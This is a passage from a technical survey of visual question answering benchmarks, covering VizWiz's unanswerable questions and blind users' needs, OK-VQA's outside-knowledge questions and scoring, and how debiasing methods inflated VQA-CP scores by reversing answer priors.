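Fine-tuning more than tripled the accuracy of Goyal and colleagues' network, from 0.137 to 0.466. Multiplying the improvement on each answer type by that type's share of the questions gives its contribution to this gain.

| Answer type | Share of questions | Before | After | Contribution to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 4.80% | 0.598 | 0.675 | 0.004 |
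| Number | 1.69% | 0.045 | 0.220 | 0.003 |
| Unanswerable | 34.6% | 0.070 | 0.781 | 0.246 |
| Other | 58.91% | 0.142 | 0.275 | 0.078 |

The contributions add up to 0.331, which matches the reported gain of 0.329 apart from rounding and small inaccuracies in the shares. Unanswerable questions account for 0.711 × 0.346 = 0.246, or about three quarters of the total.

Before fine-tuning, the model had little chance on these questions because, as Davis points out, a system whose training questions all had answers will always give an answer. Its score of 0.070 probably comes from questions where a few annotators had guessed and the model's answer happened to match theirs. Fine-tuning added "unanswerable" to its possible answers and provided thousands of examples of when to use it.

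That is useful to learn, because a wrong answer about a medicine or an oven can do harm, but it is different from learning to read labels or recognize household products. By the same arithmetic, accuracy on the answerable questions alone rose from about 0.17 to about 0.30.

One overall score can therefore describe very different systems. Suppose a model never declines to answer and still scores 0.070 on unanswerable questions. To reach 0.466 overall, it would need about 0.68 on the answerable ones, more than twice what the fine-tuned network achieved. Compared with that network, it would be much better for users with clear photographs and much worse for those with bad ones. Someone comparing models on VizWiz needs at least separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

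Gurari and colleagues do not explain why the unanswerable share is 34.6% here and 28.63% elsewhere in their paper. Most likely, the larger figure describes the test set and the smaller one the whole dataset. Weighting the scores for each answer type by the shares in the table gives almost exactly the overall test accuracy, both before and after fine-tuning. Using 28.63% for the unanswerable share and adding the difference to "other" would give about 0.44 after fine-tuning instead of 0.466. If 34.6% of the 8,000 test questions are unanswerable, the share in the remaining 23,173 must be about 26.6% to give 28.63% overall. A difference of that size between splits is plausible, because the share in the later release is 27% for training and 32% for validation.

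The two figures may also use different counting rules. The 28.63% counts questions where at least half of the annotators gave one of the two "unanswerable" replies. Zeng and colleagues explain that in VQA v2, each of the ten answers has a type, and the question takes the most frequent one. If VizWiz follows a similar rule, a question could be classed as "unanswerable" with only four such answers out of ten, when the other six are split between types. Such cases are probably too rare to account for much of the difference.

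### Predicting whether a question is answerable

VizWiz also has a separate task in which a system only predicts whether a question is answerable. The system gives each question a probability of being unanswerable. Researchers rank the questions by this probability and calculate average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For any cutoff in the ranking, precision is the share of questions above it that are unanswerable, and recall is the share of all unanswerable questions that are above it. Average precision is therefore higher when a system ranks unanswerable questions first.

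An existing method for detecting irrelevant questions, which captions the image and checks how well the question fits the caption, scored 30.6 on VizWiz. This is no better than chance, because a random ranking would score about the same as the share of unanswerable questions, which is roughly 30. The method's training data paired questions with clear photographs that contradicted them, such as "Why is the ground wet?" with a picture of dry ground, and included nothing like a photograph with a finger over the lens.

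Gurari and colleagues trained a network on VizWiz that scored 71.7 with both the image and the question, 64.0 with the image alone, and 49.0 with the question alone. The wording of a question is therefore informative, perhaps because expiration dates are harder to photograph than shirts. But most of the signal is in the photograph, and a system can do fairly well by recognizing bad pictures without using the question.

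This shortcut can be much stronger in artificial data. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a benchmark whose unanswerable questions come from blanking out table cells. A classifier given only the images identified those questions with over 99% accuracy.

Chiu and colleagues made the task more useful by also predicting why a question is unanswerable. A user should retake an unrecognizable picture, but point the camera elsewhere if the relevant object is missing. Their best model scored 74.0 on answerability, slightly above the earlier score of 71.7, though they divided the data differently. On unanswerable questions, it scored 87.7 at detecting unrecognizable pictures.

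### Results from recent models

Researchers still compete on VizWiz every year. Gurari (2022) reports in *VizWiz Grand Challenge Workshop at CVPR 2022* that the 2022 challenges attracted 72 teams across three tasks. By 2024, entrants were combining several large pretrained models, including Le, Nguyen-Mau and colleagues (2024) in *Leveraging Large Vision-Language Models for Visual Question Answering in VizWiz Grand Challenge*. The workshop that Gurari and colleagues scheduled for June 2026 covers videos as well as photographs.

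Accuracy has risen considerably since 2018, although the available figures are hard to compare. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 70.1% on the VizWiz server for GIT2, a Microsoft model from 2022, on its *image question answering* page. Its *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val-lite)* page covers a small part of the validation set. In results from February 2026, one version of Qwen2.5-VL scores 53.7% there and InternVL3 scores 47.04%. The newer models may have lost points for their wording, for example by explaining that a picture is blurred when the expected answer is "unanswerable", so their lower scores do not necessarily mean that they understood the photographs less well.

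Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, avoided these scoring problems and tested the effect of image quality more directly. They selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of packaged products and used the same instruction to ask four models to describe the product. Researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description had to get the brand and variety right, so "grilled chicken" for fried chicken counted as an error.

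| Model | No image flaws (%) | Flawed images (%) | Several flaws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 71.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

Garg and colleagues excluded any photograph in which they could not identify the product themselves, so the failures come from pictures that sighted people could still make out, sometimes after searching for the product online. Because the task was the same throughout, most of the drop must be due to the photographs. GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes on the clear images, which also came from blind photographers, so household products themselves were evidently not the difficulty for it. Blur hurt performance most, followed by poor framing and then rotation.

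The stronger models of 2025 did much better on flawed photographs than the open models, but still got at least a quarter of them wrong. Newer models may well do better. The selection also leaves out pictures too poor for anyone to identify, for which the right answer is that they can't be identified.

Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, tested whether models say when they cannot answer a question. They gave six models 600 VizWiz questions, including 230 that crowdworkers had marked as unanswerable. Without special instructions, GPT-4V indicated that it could not answer in 82% of those cases, but Gemini and LLaVA did so in only 14%. Instructing them to check whether the question was answerable raised the rate to 51% for Gemini and 74% for LLaVA, but they also declined more questions that crowdworkers had been able to answer.

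These models were from 2023 and 2024, and later ones still varied widely in how often they abstained. *VB* (2026) found that GPT-5 abstained 78 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times on 300 items from a different benchmark, which ask about what is visible in a picture.

The instructions also matter for interpreting current VizWiz results. *HalluPrism* (2026) used the 4,319 validation questions and told models to return "unanswerable" if the image was too unclear. *From Knowing to Abstaining* objects that an explicit option like this tests whether a model can judge answerability on request, but not whether it would decline unprompted, which matters when someone simply asks "What is this?".

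The crowdworkers' labels are also not fully reliable. Huh and colleagues hired 20 people with experience in describing images for blind users, who answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had labelled unanswerable. Often a few crowdworkers had answered too but were outvoted. The experts also failed to answer 61 questions that the crowd had answered, some of them about objects the experts did not know. The experts declined only 57% of the questions labelled unanswerable, a smaller share than GPT-4V, so a low score on this measure can come from looking more closely at the photograph.

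### Whether short answers suit the users

In Huh and colleagues' sample, the crowdworkers' answers average 1.7 words, and those of the experts, whom the team had encouraged to give detail, average 41.2. In a preliminary survey, eight blind and low-vision people preferred the long answers 75% more often than the short ones. They ranked the short answer higher when the question was about one specific attribute, such as the color of a T-shirt. The survey was small, but this exception makes sense, because a single word fully answers a question about color but rarely answers "What is this?" fully.

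Vague questions also have several correct answers. *BLaVe-CoT* (Cheng and Ruan, 2025) gives the example of a picture for which the annotators answered "What is this?" with both "table" and "headphone", each correct for a different part of the image. Soft accuracy favors whichever word more annotators chose, which may not name the object the user meant.

Cheng and Ruan built a system to predict whether all the valid answers to a question refer to the same region of the image. It proposes three answers, outlines the part of the image each one describes, and compares the outlines and the answers' meanings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.20 on questions from VQA v2 and 79.83 on questions from VizWiz. The score measures only how well the system identifies questions with a single region, so part of the difference could come from how common these questions are in each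 set.

Detail also affects how much people trust an answer. Huh and colleagues had 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people evaluate long answers from experts, GPT-4V and Gemini. Sighted people who could see the pictures rated Gemini's answers clearly less correct than the others. The blind and low-vision participants found answers from all three sources highly plausible, rating them 0.84 out of 1 on average. In interviews, they said that detail made an answer more convincing and expressions of uncertainty made it less so, so a model that warns about a blurred photograph can be trusted less than one that guesses. Gemini's answers were brief but seldom expressed uncertainty.

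The applications blind people use have since moved beyond single questions with one-word answers. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in March 2025 and found that about 77% used AI tools at least weekly to identify products. The most common error they encountered was missing information, such as a brand or an ingredient. More than half stressed that they would use only AI, and no human helper, when privacy mattered most. The privacy filter removed such situations from VizWiz, so the dataset provides little evidence about them.

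Newer studies collect data from people using such tools. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people using an application based on GPT-4o. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how blind users can control the answers they get in a conversation, which most assistive tools give them few ways to do. VizWiz scores only the first reply, but in a conversation a user can follow "What is this?" with a request for the cooking instructions or the expiration date.

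## OK-VQA (2019): questions that need knowledge from outside the image

OK-VQA (Outside Knowledge VQA) uses COCO photographs, as VQA v2 does, but its questions require knowledge that the images don't contain. Marino and colleagues built it because workers had judged most questions in the original VQA data easy enough for a young child. Questions like "How many apples are there?" and "What color is the bowl?" require no outside knowledge, so they can't test whether a system can combine image recognition with outside facts.

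Two smaller datasets, KB-VQA (2,402 questions) and FVQA (5,826 questions), already required such facts. For FVQA, annotators picked an entry from a fixed knowledge base, such as "dog is mammal", and wrote a question around it, so a system could do well by finding that entry. Marino and colleagues supplied no facts with the OK-VQA questions, so a system must work out what it needs to know and where to find it.

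### Collecting and filtering the questions

The team showed random COCO photographs to workers on Mechanical Turk and asked for questions that would fool a "smart robot", a prompt similar to the one used for the original VQA data. The questions had to relate to the picture and require outside knowledge. The team told workers not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something there were. Five other workers then answered each question.

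Many of the 86,700 questions did not follow these instructions. Some asked for a simple count, some made no sense, and others did not require looking at the image. Marino and colleagues reviewed the questions by hand and kept 34,921.

The team then filtered the questions to weaken the answer priors. Workers who saw snow often asked "What season is it?", and the answer was nearly always "winter". They removed questions when more than five shared the same most common answer, and dropped questions on which no two annotators agreed. This cut the remaining questions by about 60%. The final dataset has 14,055 questions, with 9,009 for training and 5,046 for testing.

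With this limit, a system that always gives the same answer scores close to zero, because no answer is the agreed answer to more than about 0.1% of the test questions. The exact limit depends on how researchers process the answers. In *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering*, Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) normalized the answers again and took a majority vote. The 500 most frequent answers then covered 3,144 training questions, or about six questions per answer.

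The photographs are ordinary COCO scenes. An automatic scene classifier found 360 of its 365 scene types among them, and the five missing types, such as volcanoes, are rare in COCO too. When a model does worse on OK-VQA than on VQA v2, unfamiliar photographs are therefore not the reason, though they could be on VizWiz. The questions (8.1 words on average, against 6.1 in VQA v2), the answer frequencies and the required knowledge all change together, and any of them can lower the score.

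### Scoring with five answers

The VQA scoring rule expects ten answers per question, but OK-VQA has five, so Marino and colleagues count each one twice. An answer that matches one annotator therefore counts as two matches and scores 0.6 under the official averaged rule, compared with 0.3 on VQA v2. An answer that matches two annotators counts as four matches and gets the full point.

Under the simpler formula min(n/3, 1), which some papers use, an answer that matches only one annotator earns 0.67. *Entity-Focused Dense Passage Retrieval for Outside-Knowledge Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2022) reports both scores for its best system, 54.35% by the official rule and 55.23% by the simpler one. The two rules differ only when exactly one annotator agrees, and then by 6.67 percentage points. The 0.88-point gap therefore means that about 13% (0.88/6.67) of the system's answers matched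 just one annotator.

Marino and colleagues also reduce every answer to its stem, so that singular and plural forms count as the same word. Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (*Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models*, 2021) explain that stemming produced non-words such as "poni tail" in version 1.0 of the dataset. Version 1.1 uses a different stemming algorithm and has more natural answers.

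Stemming makes little difference to a classifier, which can pick "poni tail" directly from its answer vocabulary. A generative model will write "pony tail" and score zero unless the scorer stems its answer in the same way. The examples that Saha and colleagues published in 2026 still include the stems "refriger", "veget" and "hors". In another example, the expected answer is "hot dog" and the model answers "hotdog", which an exact comparison would reject.

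### Recognition, recall and combination

To answer the question about the president and the teddy bear, a system has to recognize the toy, recall whom it was named after, and combine the two. *Disentangling Knowledge-based and Visual Reasoning by Question Decomposition in KB-VQA* (2024) divides such questions the same way, into visual information, external knowledge and a step that integrates them.

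A system that answers "Lincoln" may have mistaken the bear for a dog, or it may not know where the name "teddy bear" comes from. It may also recognize the bear and know the origin of the name but fail to connect them. The score is zero in each case. "Theodore Roosevelt" would also score zero if all the annotators wrote "Teddy Roosevelt".

A correct answer does not prove that all three steps worked, either. Few presidents are associated with stuffed animals, so a language model could guess Roosevelt from the question alone.

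A system's intermediate results can show where it went wrong. In one case Wu and Mooney describe, their system correctly focused on the word "NORWOOD" on a bus but did not identify it as the destination. In another, a retrieved sentence about pizza misled the part of the system that writes the answer, which received only text and so could not check whether the pizza in the photograph had a thin crust.

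In *Select, Substitute, Search*, Jain, Kothyari and colleagues (2021) measured each of their system's three steps separately on 2,640 OK-VQA questions. For "What is this animal poached for?", the system has to select the words "this animal", substitute "elephant", and search the web with the new question. It selected the right words for 67.2% of the questions, substituted the right object for 55.1%, and gave the right answer for 30.5%.

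They also gave the system correctly rewritten questions, which removed the need to identify the object. With their best text-reading component, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 37.6%. More than 60% of the answers were still wrong, so finding and reading the relevant text was a bigger obstacle for this system than identifying the object.

### The 2019 results

Marino and colleagues tested two leading VQA models of the time, BAN and MUTAN, which differ in how they combine features of the image and the question. They also built a simple retrieval system called ArticleNet. It forms search queries by combining words from the question with objects and scenes recognized in the image, then retrieves about 100 Wikipedia articles per question. From each article it keeps the few sentences that best match the queries. A network then predicts which sentences and words contain the answer.

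| System | OK-VQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ArticleNet alone | 5.28 |
| Question-only network | 14.93 |
| Simple network with question and image | 20.67 |
| BAN | 25.17 |
| BAN with ArticleNet | 25.61 |
| MUTAN | 26.41 |
| MUTAN with ArticleNet | 27.84 |
| The better of MUTAN and ArticleNet on each question | 28.47 |

For comparison, the best entry in the 2018 VQA competition had scored 72.41% on VQA v2. Retrieved articles added only 1.43 points to MUTAN's accuracy. With them, accuracy on questions about brands and products rose from 18.95% to 23.95%, while accuracy on questions about plants and animals fell slightly.

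Better image recognition did not help much either. When Marino and colleagues replaced MUTAN's image network with a much smaller one, accuracy fell by less than three points, to 23.64%. They concluded that the main difficulty was retrieving the relevant knowledge and reasoning with it.

A shortage of training data is another possible cause, since OK-VQA has only about a fiftieth as many training questions as VQA v2. To examine this, the team trained MUTAN on progressively smaller random subsets of the training set and tested each version on the full test set. This experiment can't show how much a larger training set would help.

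Salaberria and colleagues later trained an image-based model that scored 29.6% when trained on OK-VQA alone and 35.7% when trained on VQA v2 first. VQA v2 contains few of the facts that OK-VQA requires, so most of this six-point gain probably came from more training on photographs and short answers. Some of the low accuracy in 2019 therefore probably had little to do with missing facts.

### Knowledge stored in the model

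In 2019, models lacked most of the knowledge needed from outside the image, so a system had to look it up. A large language model that has learned to predict the text of millions of documents can often state such facts, like where the teddy bear got its name, without searching for them.

To test how much a model can answer from such stored knowledge, Salaberria and colleagues replaced each photograph with a short automatic caption. BERT, a language model from 2018, read the caption and the question and chose an answer. After initial training on VQA v2, it scored 36.0% on OK-VQA, about the same as the 35.7% of a similar-sized model that received image features. On VQA v2, the caption-based approach did less well. For many OK-VQA questions, a one-sentence caption evidently conveys enough of the picture, and the answer then depends on what the model has already learned.

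The jump in accuracy came with GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI. Wu and Mooney list the scores and knowledge sources of earlier systems. Several of these systems use ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

| System | Source of knowledge | OK-VQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptBert | ConceptNet | 33.7 |
| VRR | Google Search | 39.2 |
| MAVEx | Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images | 39.4 |
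| PICa | GPT-3 | 48.0 |
| KAT with Wu and Mooney's retrieval | GPT-3 and Wikipedia | 54.35 |

PICa gives GPT-3 a caption, the question and 16 solved examples, and does not search for anything. It still beat the best earlier system by almost nine points. The examples and the model's size may both have helped. *Boosting Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Structured Context Reasoning* (2026) lists 35.9% for PNP-VQA, which uses an 11-billion-parameter language model and no examples.

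Retrieval could still improve the accuracy of a system that used GPT-3. The KAT system in the last row feeds GPT-3's suggested answers and explanations, along with retrieved text, to a trained model. Wu and Mooney replaced KAT's original retrieved facts with Wikipedia passages about the objects relevant to the question. By the simple scoring formula, this raised accuracy from 50.58% to 52.24% for a single model and from 54.41% to 55.23% for an ensemble.

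Retrieved text also lets a person check the basis for an answer. Wu and Mooney took 1,000 questions that both versions of the single model had answered correctly and showed judges the evidence each version had relied on most. The judges preferred the evidence from the new retrieval system 61.8% of the time. The accuracy score does not measure this difference, because both versions were right.

A large language model can also supply hints to a small VQA model. For each question, Saha and colleagues had Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, list what to look at and which facts were relevant. The hints raised a small model's accuracy from 29.4% to 39.4%. Saha and colleagues measured this on their own selection of questions with frequent answers, so the figures are not comparable with official scores. The hints do not always contain the facts themselves. For a photograph of people drinking wine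 and the question "How old do you have to be in Canada to do this?", one hint was just "legal drinking age in Canada".

### How much outside knowledge the questions require

Some OK-VQA questions need little or no outside knowledge, despite the manual filtering. Saha and colleagues give several examples, including "What pattern is on the zebras?" and "What is the dominant shape in the tile pattern on the wall?".

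Jain and colleagues sorted the questions by what they require:

| Requirement | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Identifying an object, then using an outside source | 18% |
| Only reading text in the image | 7% |
| Personal opinion or speculation | 12% |
| No clear pattern | The rest, about 63% |

They also found questions that do not depend on the image, such as "Pigeons are also known as what?", and questions that people can answer from the image alone, such as "Which breed of dog is it?".

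These figures do not mean that only 18% of the questions need outside knowledge. Jain and colleagues' example from the unclassified group is "If wearing proper glasses what might this picture do?". The annotators answered "pop out" and "3d", which requires knowing about 3D glasses. Even their example of a question that only requires reading, "Which of these streets is famous for theater?", is debatable. The word "Broadway" is on the street sign, but someone who had never heard of Broadway could not tell that it was the answer.

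Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Jain and colleagues looked mainly for facts that a system could find with a search engine. Marino and colleagues also included common sense, such as knowing that couches belong in living rooms, and said that most of their questions need knowledge that is not in Wikipedia. By this broader definition, naming a dog's breed may count, since the photograph does not include the name. The definition reasonably justifies many questions that Jain and colleagues set aside, but not the ones about the zebra's stripes or the pigeons.

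OK-VQA results are also hard to interpret. A model can learn the names of dog breeds from labelled photographs in the same way it learns to recognize dogs. If it then does better on OK-VQA, it is unclear whether its vision or its knowledge has improved.

Jain and colleagues also object that guessing works too well. They report that 48.9% of the answers in the test set also occur in the training set, which favors classifiers that choose from a list of training answers. Marino and colleagues report a much higher figure: the 2,000 most common answers cover 88.5% of the test set. The two papers probably counted differently. A question has up to five different answers, and a list is much more likely to contain at least one of them than any particular one.

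The limit on repeated answers does not prevent this kind of guessing, because an answer can occur a few times in each set. It also does not stop a model from using knowledge to guess from the question alone. When Salaberria and colleagues gave BERT only the questions, it scored 21.2%, compared with 14.93% for the question-only network of 2019. A language model with more knowledge of the world can evidently rule out more answers without the image.

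Jain and colleagues responded with their own dataset, S3VQA. They generated questions about specific objects, such as a peacock, from Wikipedia text. They then replaced each object's name with a broader term, such as "this bird", and paired the question with a photograph. People checked the questions and removed any answerable from the image alone. Only 11.6% of the test answers occur in the training set.

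A standard classifier scored close to zero on S3VQA, and Jain and colleagues' own system scored 23.3%. Both scores are low partly because S3VQA accepts only one exact answer per question.

### Successors and current scores

Later datasets cover the same task with more questions or rarer facts. A-OKVQA (2022) has 6,702 test questions, each with ten answers. It requires more diverse and complex knowledge than OK-VQA, according to *Knowledge Acquisition Disentanglement for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2024).

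Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek contain questions about particular things rather than general types. Encyclopedic-VQA has about 221,000 distinct question-answer pairs on individual species and landmarks, and InfoSeek has 1.3 million questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles. To answer a question about a bird, for example, a system has to identify the species and then know or find a detail about it.

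*CC-VQA* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open multimodal model from 2025, on all three datasets. Its own method gives the same model retrieved Wikipedia text and prompts it to resolve conflicts between that text and what it learned in training. In *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues added a new retriever to an existing system, OMGM.

| System | OK-VQA (%) | Encyclopedic-VQA (%) | InfoSeek (%) |
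|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without retrieval | 72.4 | 20.3 | 23.7 |
| CC-VQA | 78.8 | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| OMGM with Xu and colleagues' retriever | 79.3 | 54.7 | 50.8 |

The 72.4% appears to be a score without retrieval, although *CC-VQA* does not label it as one. Percentages in different columns are not strictly comparable, because Encyclopedic-VQA uses a learned measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. Even so, the model can answer most OK-VQA questions from its weights but only about a fifth to a quarter of the others. *ReAG* (2025) reports a similar pattern on InfoSeek, with about 20% for the same model alone and about 40% for systems with retrieval.

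OK-VQA is therefore no longer a good test of whether a system can look things up. Several systems that retrieve text, including the original OMGM at 66.6%, score below Qwen2.5-VL-7B without retrieval, presumably because weaker models write their answers. Recent models may also have trained on some of the questions and answers, which have been public since 2019.

Small differences between the top systems mean little. The half point between CC-VQA and Xu and colleagues' system is less than the 0.9 points that Wu and Mooney's best system gained from a change of scoring formula. The larger gain over the original OMGM is also hard to attribute. Accuracy rose by 12.7 points, but the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five retrieved results rose by only seven, from 73.4% to 80.4%. Better ranking within those results may explain some of the difference.

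On the newer datasets, finding the right article is often the main problem. Most retrievers search for pictures that look like the photograph, and different species can look alike. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, such a retriever ranks four other birds above the correct one, a raven. Xu and colleagues instead train a multimodal language model to represent what the image shows and to separate similar-looking subjects, and their retriever ranks the raven first. Across Encyclopedic-VQA, though, it ranks the right article first for only 24.7% of the questions, up from 13.3% with the best earlier image-matching retriever they tested.

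Retrieved text can also make a correct answer wrong. On 10,000 InfoSeek questions, *CC-VQA* found that ordinary retrieval corrected a wrong answer in 16.82% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 10.53%. With its method for handling conflicts, the figures were 18.63% and 7.69%. Ordinary retrieval's net gain here is about six points, compared with 18 in the full InfoSeek results, so the two comparisons probably used different baselines.

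Models can still answer incorrectly when they have the necessary text. When the researchers added the correct section of the correct article to the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary retrieval answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, and CC-VQA answered 66.5% correctly.

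## How methods exploited the construction of VQA-CP (2019 to 2022)

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2 in 2018, and by 2021 the best debiasing methods scored over 66%. Most of the improvement came on yes/no and number questions, where a method can do well by reversing the answer priors of the training set. The same methods brought almost no improvement on tests built in other ways.

Many debiasing methods train the main model alongside a deliberately biased one, while others add training examples. In *Discovering the Unknown Knowns*, Kil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) copied questions from one photograph to others showing similar objects, and used object labels to work out the new answers. If the question is "Is there a cat on the pillow?" and a detector finds only a pillow in the new photograph, the answer is "no". Two other methods, HINT and SCR, use records of where people look in a photograph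 to steer the model toward the relevant region.

### How Learned-Mixin works

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start with a bias-only model that receives just the question type, so it can learn only how often each answer occurs for that type. They then train the main model, UpDn, in combination with it. In the simplest version, the combined probability of an answer is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

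p̂ ∝ p × b,

where p comes from the main model and b from the bias-only model. Training compares p̂ with the correct answer but adjusts only the main model. At test time, the main model answers alone.

In the earlier dog example, the image favors black by 3 to 1 but the training prior favors white by 4 to 1, so an ordinary model learns odds of 3/4 for black and answers "white". When the main model is combined with a bias-only model, the bias-only model supplies the factor of 1/4, so the main model needs to supply only the factor of 3. The main model then answers "black" when used on its own.

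This works if the question type and the rest of the example are independent once the answer is known. Clark and colleagues thought this assumption was often too strong, and tested it on a text task with three possible labels and an artificial clue to the right one. When the main model could detect that the clue was unreliable, it learned to cancel out the bias-only model. Used alone, the main model then gave the label matching the clue a probability of only 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

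Learned-Mixin therefore lets the main model decide how much the bias should count in each example:

p̂ ∝ p × b^g,

where g is a weight of zero or more that the main model computes from the image and question. For "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer "no" was correct, g was 4.65. For "Is this a photo or painting?", which "no" cannot answer, it was 0.00.

The model can also set g to zero everywhere, which removes the bias term's effect, and learn the priors itself. A variant called Learned-Mixin+H discourages this by penalizing the entropy of the weighted bias term, which is highest when that term weights all answers equally.

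| Training method | VQA-CP v2 test (%) |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 39.18 |
| More weight on examples that the bias-only model gets wrong | 40.06 |
| Simple product | 39.93 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.69 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.05 |

The simple product, which in theory removes the prior, gained less than a point. Most of the gain came from the variable weight, g, and the dog example suggests a reason. If g is 2, the prior of 4 to 1 for white counts as 16 to 1. To bring the combined odds of black to 3 to 4, the main model has to supply odds of 12 to 1, the same as under the reversed prior. Even for a photograph that shows nothing useful, it has to favor black by 4 to 1. A weight above 1 can therefore train the main model to reverse the prior, which is ideal for VQA-CP but wrong almost anywhere else. Clark and colleagues did not test for this, and g varies between examples, but several of the weights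 they published are well above 1.

The scores by answer type also point to reversal. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues compare published results with their own UpDn baseline, which they call BUTD. The baseline scored 38.82% overall and Learned-Mixin+H scored 52.01%. The shares in the table below are the ones that reproduce the overall scores.

| Answer type | Share of questions | Baseline (%) | Learned-Mixin+H (%) | Contribution to gain (points) |
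|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 29% | 42.98 | 72.58 | 8.6 |
| Number | 15% | 12.18 | 31.12 | 2.9 |
| Other | 56% | 43.95 | 46.97 | 1.7 |

Yes/no and number questions make up less than half of the test set but account for 87% of the gain.

### Three faults in how researchers used the benchmark

Teney and colleagues' first objection was that most methods rely on knowing how the split was made. For example, Learned-Mixin's bias-only model receives the question types that define the split. Such a method would need considerable rework if the bias came from somewhere else, such as the objects in the photographs. A method can also benefit, even unintentionally, from answer frequencies being roughly inverted between the training and test sets.

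They also criticized the use of the test set to choose models. Without a validation set, researchers often picked the settings and stopping point that gave the best test score. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of their entropy penalty this way and called it "an important caveat". Choosing by test score uses information about conditions that are supposed to be unknown in advance. This helps more than it would on an ordinary test set, because the best settings for changed priors can be very different from the best settings for the training data.

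Their remaining objection is to the usual check that a method still works on ordinary data. Researchers retrained the model on VQA v2 and reported its accuracy there, so they were not measuring the model they had trained on VQA-CP. Answers in VQA v2 are also more balanced, and reversing a nearly even prior lowers accuracy only a little. A method that badly harms in-distribution accuracy when trained on VQA-CP can therefore show almost no loss after retraining on VQA v2.

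*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* later listed 16 debiasing methods and found all three faults in most of them.

### Random guessing with the priors reversed

Teney and colleagues built several deliberately useless methods to show how much these faults could inflate a score. One, mentioned earlier, guesses answers at random in proportion to their training frequency. Another makes each answer's probability inversely proportional to its training count for the question type, so it favors rare answers. The example below applies both to invented counts.

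| Question type | Answer | Training count | Chance when following the counts | Chance when reversing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is there a | no | 900 | 90% | 10% |
| is there a | yes | 100 | 10% | 90% |
| what color is the | white | 600 | 60% | 1% |
| what color is the | blue | 300 | 30% | 2% |
| what color is the | gray | 60 | 6% | 11% |
| what color is the | teal | 30 | 3% | 22% |
| what color is the | mauve | 10 | 1% | 65% |

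If the agreed answer to every "is there a" question in the test set is "yes", reversed guessing is right 90% of the time. For colors, it mostly guesses "mauve", which is almost always wrong. It never guesses "black", which may be the most common answer in the test set, because "black" doesn't occur in this training list.

Teney and colleagues also altered the trained UpDn baseline. In one version, they masked its top answer so that it always returned its second-ranked answer.

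Another method added a penalty during training. It paired each question with the image from another question and penalized the model for giving the original answer a high probability, since the random image provides no evidence for it. A weight λ sets the strength of this random-image regularizer. The penalty is lowest when the original answer has a probability of zero, so it does more than discourage confident guesses. If the answer to most training questions of one type is "no", it pushes the model toward "yes".

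For each method, the team held out 8,000 VQA-CP training questions to measure in-distribution accuracy without retraining. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn baseline | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| Random guessing | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
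| Reversed random guessing | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| Top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| Random-image regularizer, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
| Random-image regularizer, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

Reversed guessing uses only the opening words of the question and ignores the image. It still beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, including Learned-Mixin+H. Masking the top answer nearly doubled the baseline's yes/no score, from 42.98% to 82.44%, because the baseline's second choice is usually the opposite answer. The two scores add up to more than 100% because annotators disagreed on some questions and both answers earned credit.

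The random-image regularizer with λ = 12 had the highest overall test score in the comparison, at 55.37%. "Other" questions contributed only about 0.1 points of its 16.55-point gain over the baseline. Accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 10.49 points, but the drop appeared to be only 2.69 points after retraining on VQA v2.

Some accuracy losses were still visible after retraining. Learned-Mixin+H scored only 56.35% on VQA v2, and Kil and colleagues noted that many methods designed for VQA-CP reduce accuracy there.

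### Gains on "other" questions

Teney and colleagues thought VQA-CP was still worth using, but recommended concentrating on "other" questions, which are much harder to answer by guessing. They asked researchers to test the same trained model on both the test set with changed priors and 8,000 questions held out from the training set. They also wanted baselines tuned as carefully as new methods, and results averaged over several runs when gains are small. For future benchmarks, they suggested several splits with different kinds and degrees of shift.

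Some methods do improve "other" questions. Teney and colleagues trained and tested several on these questions alone:

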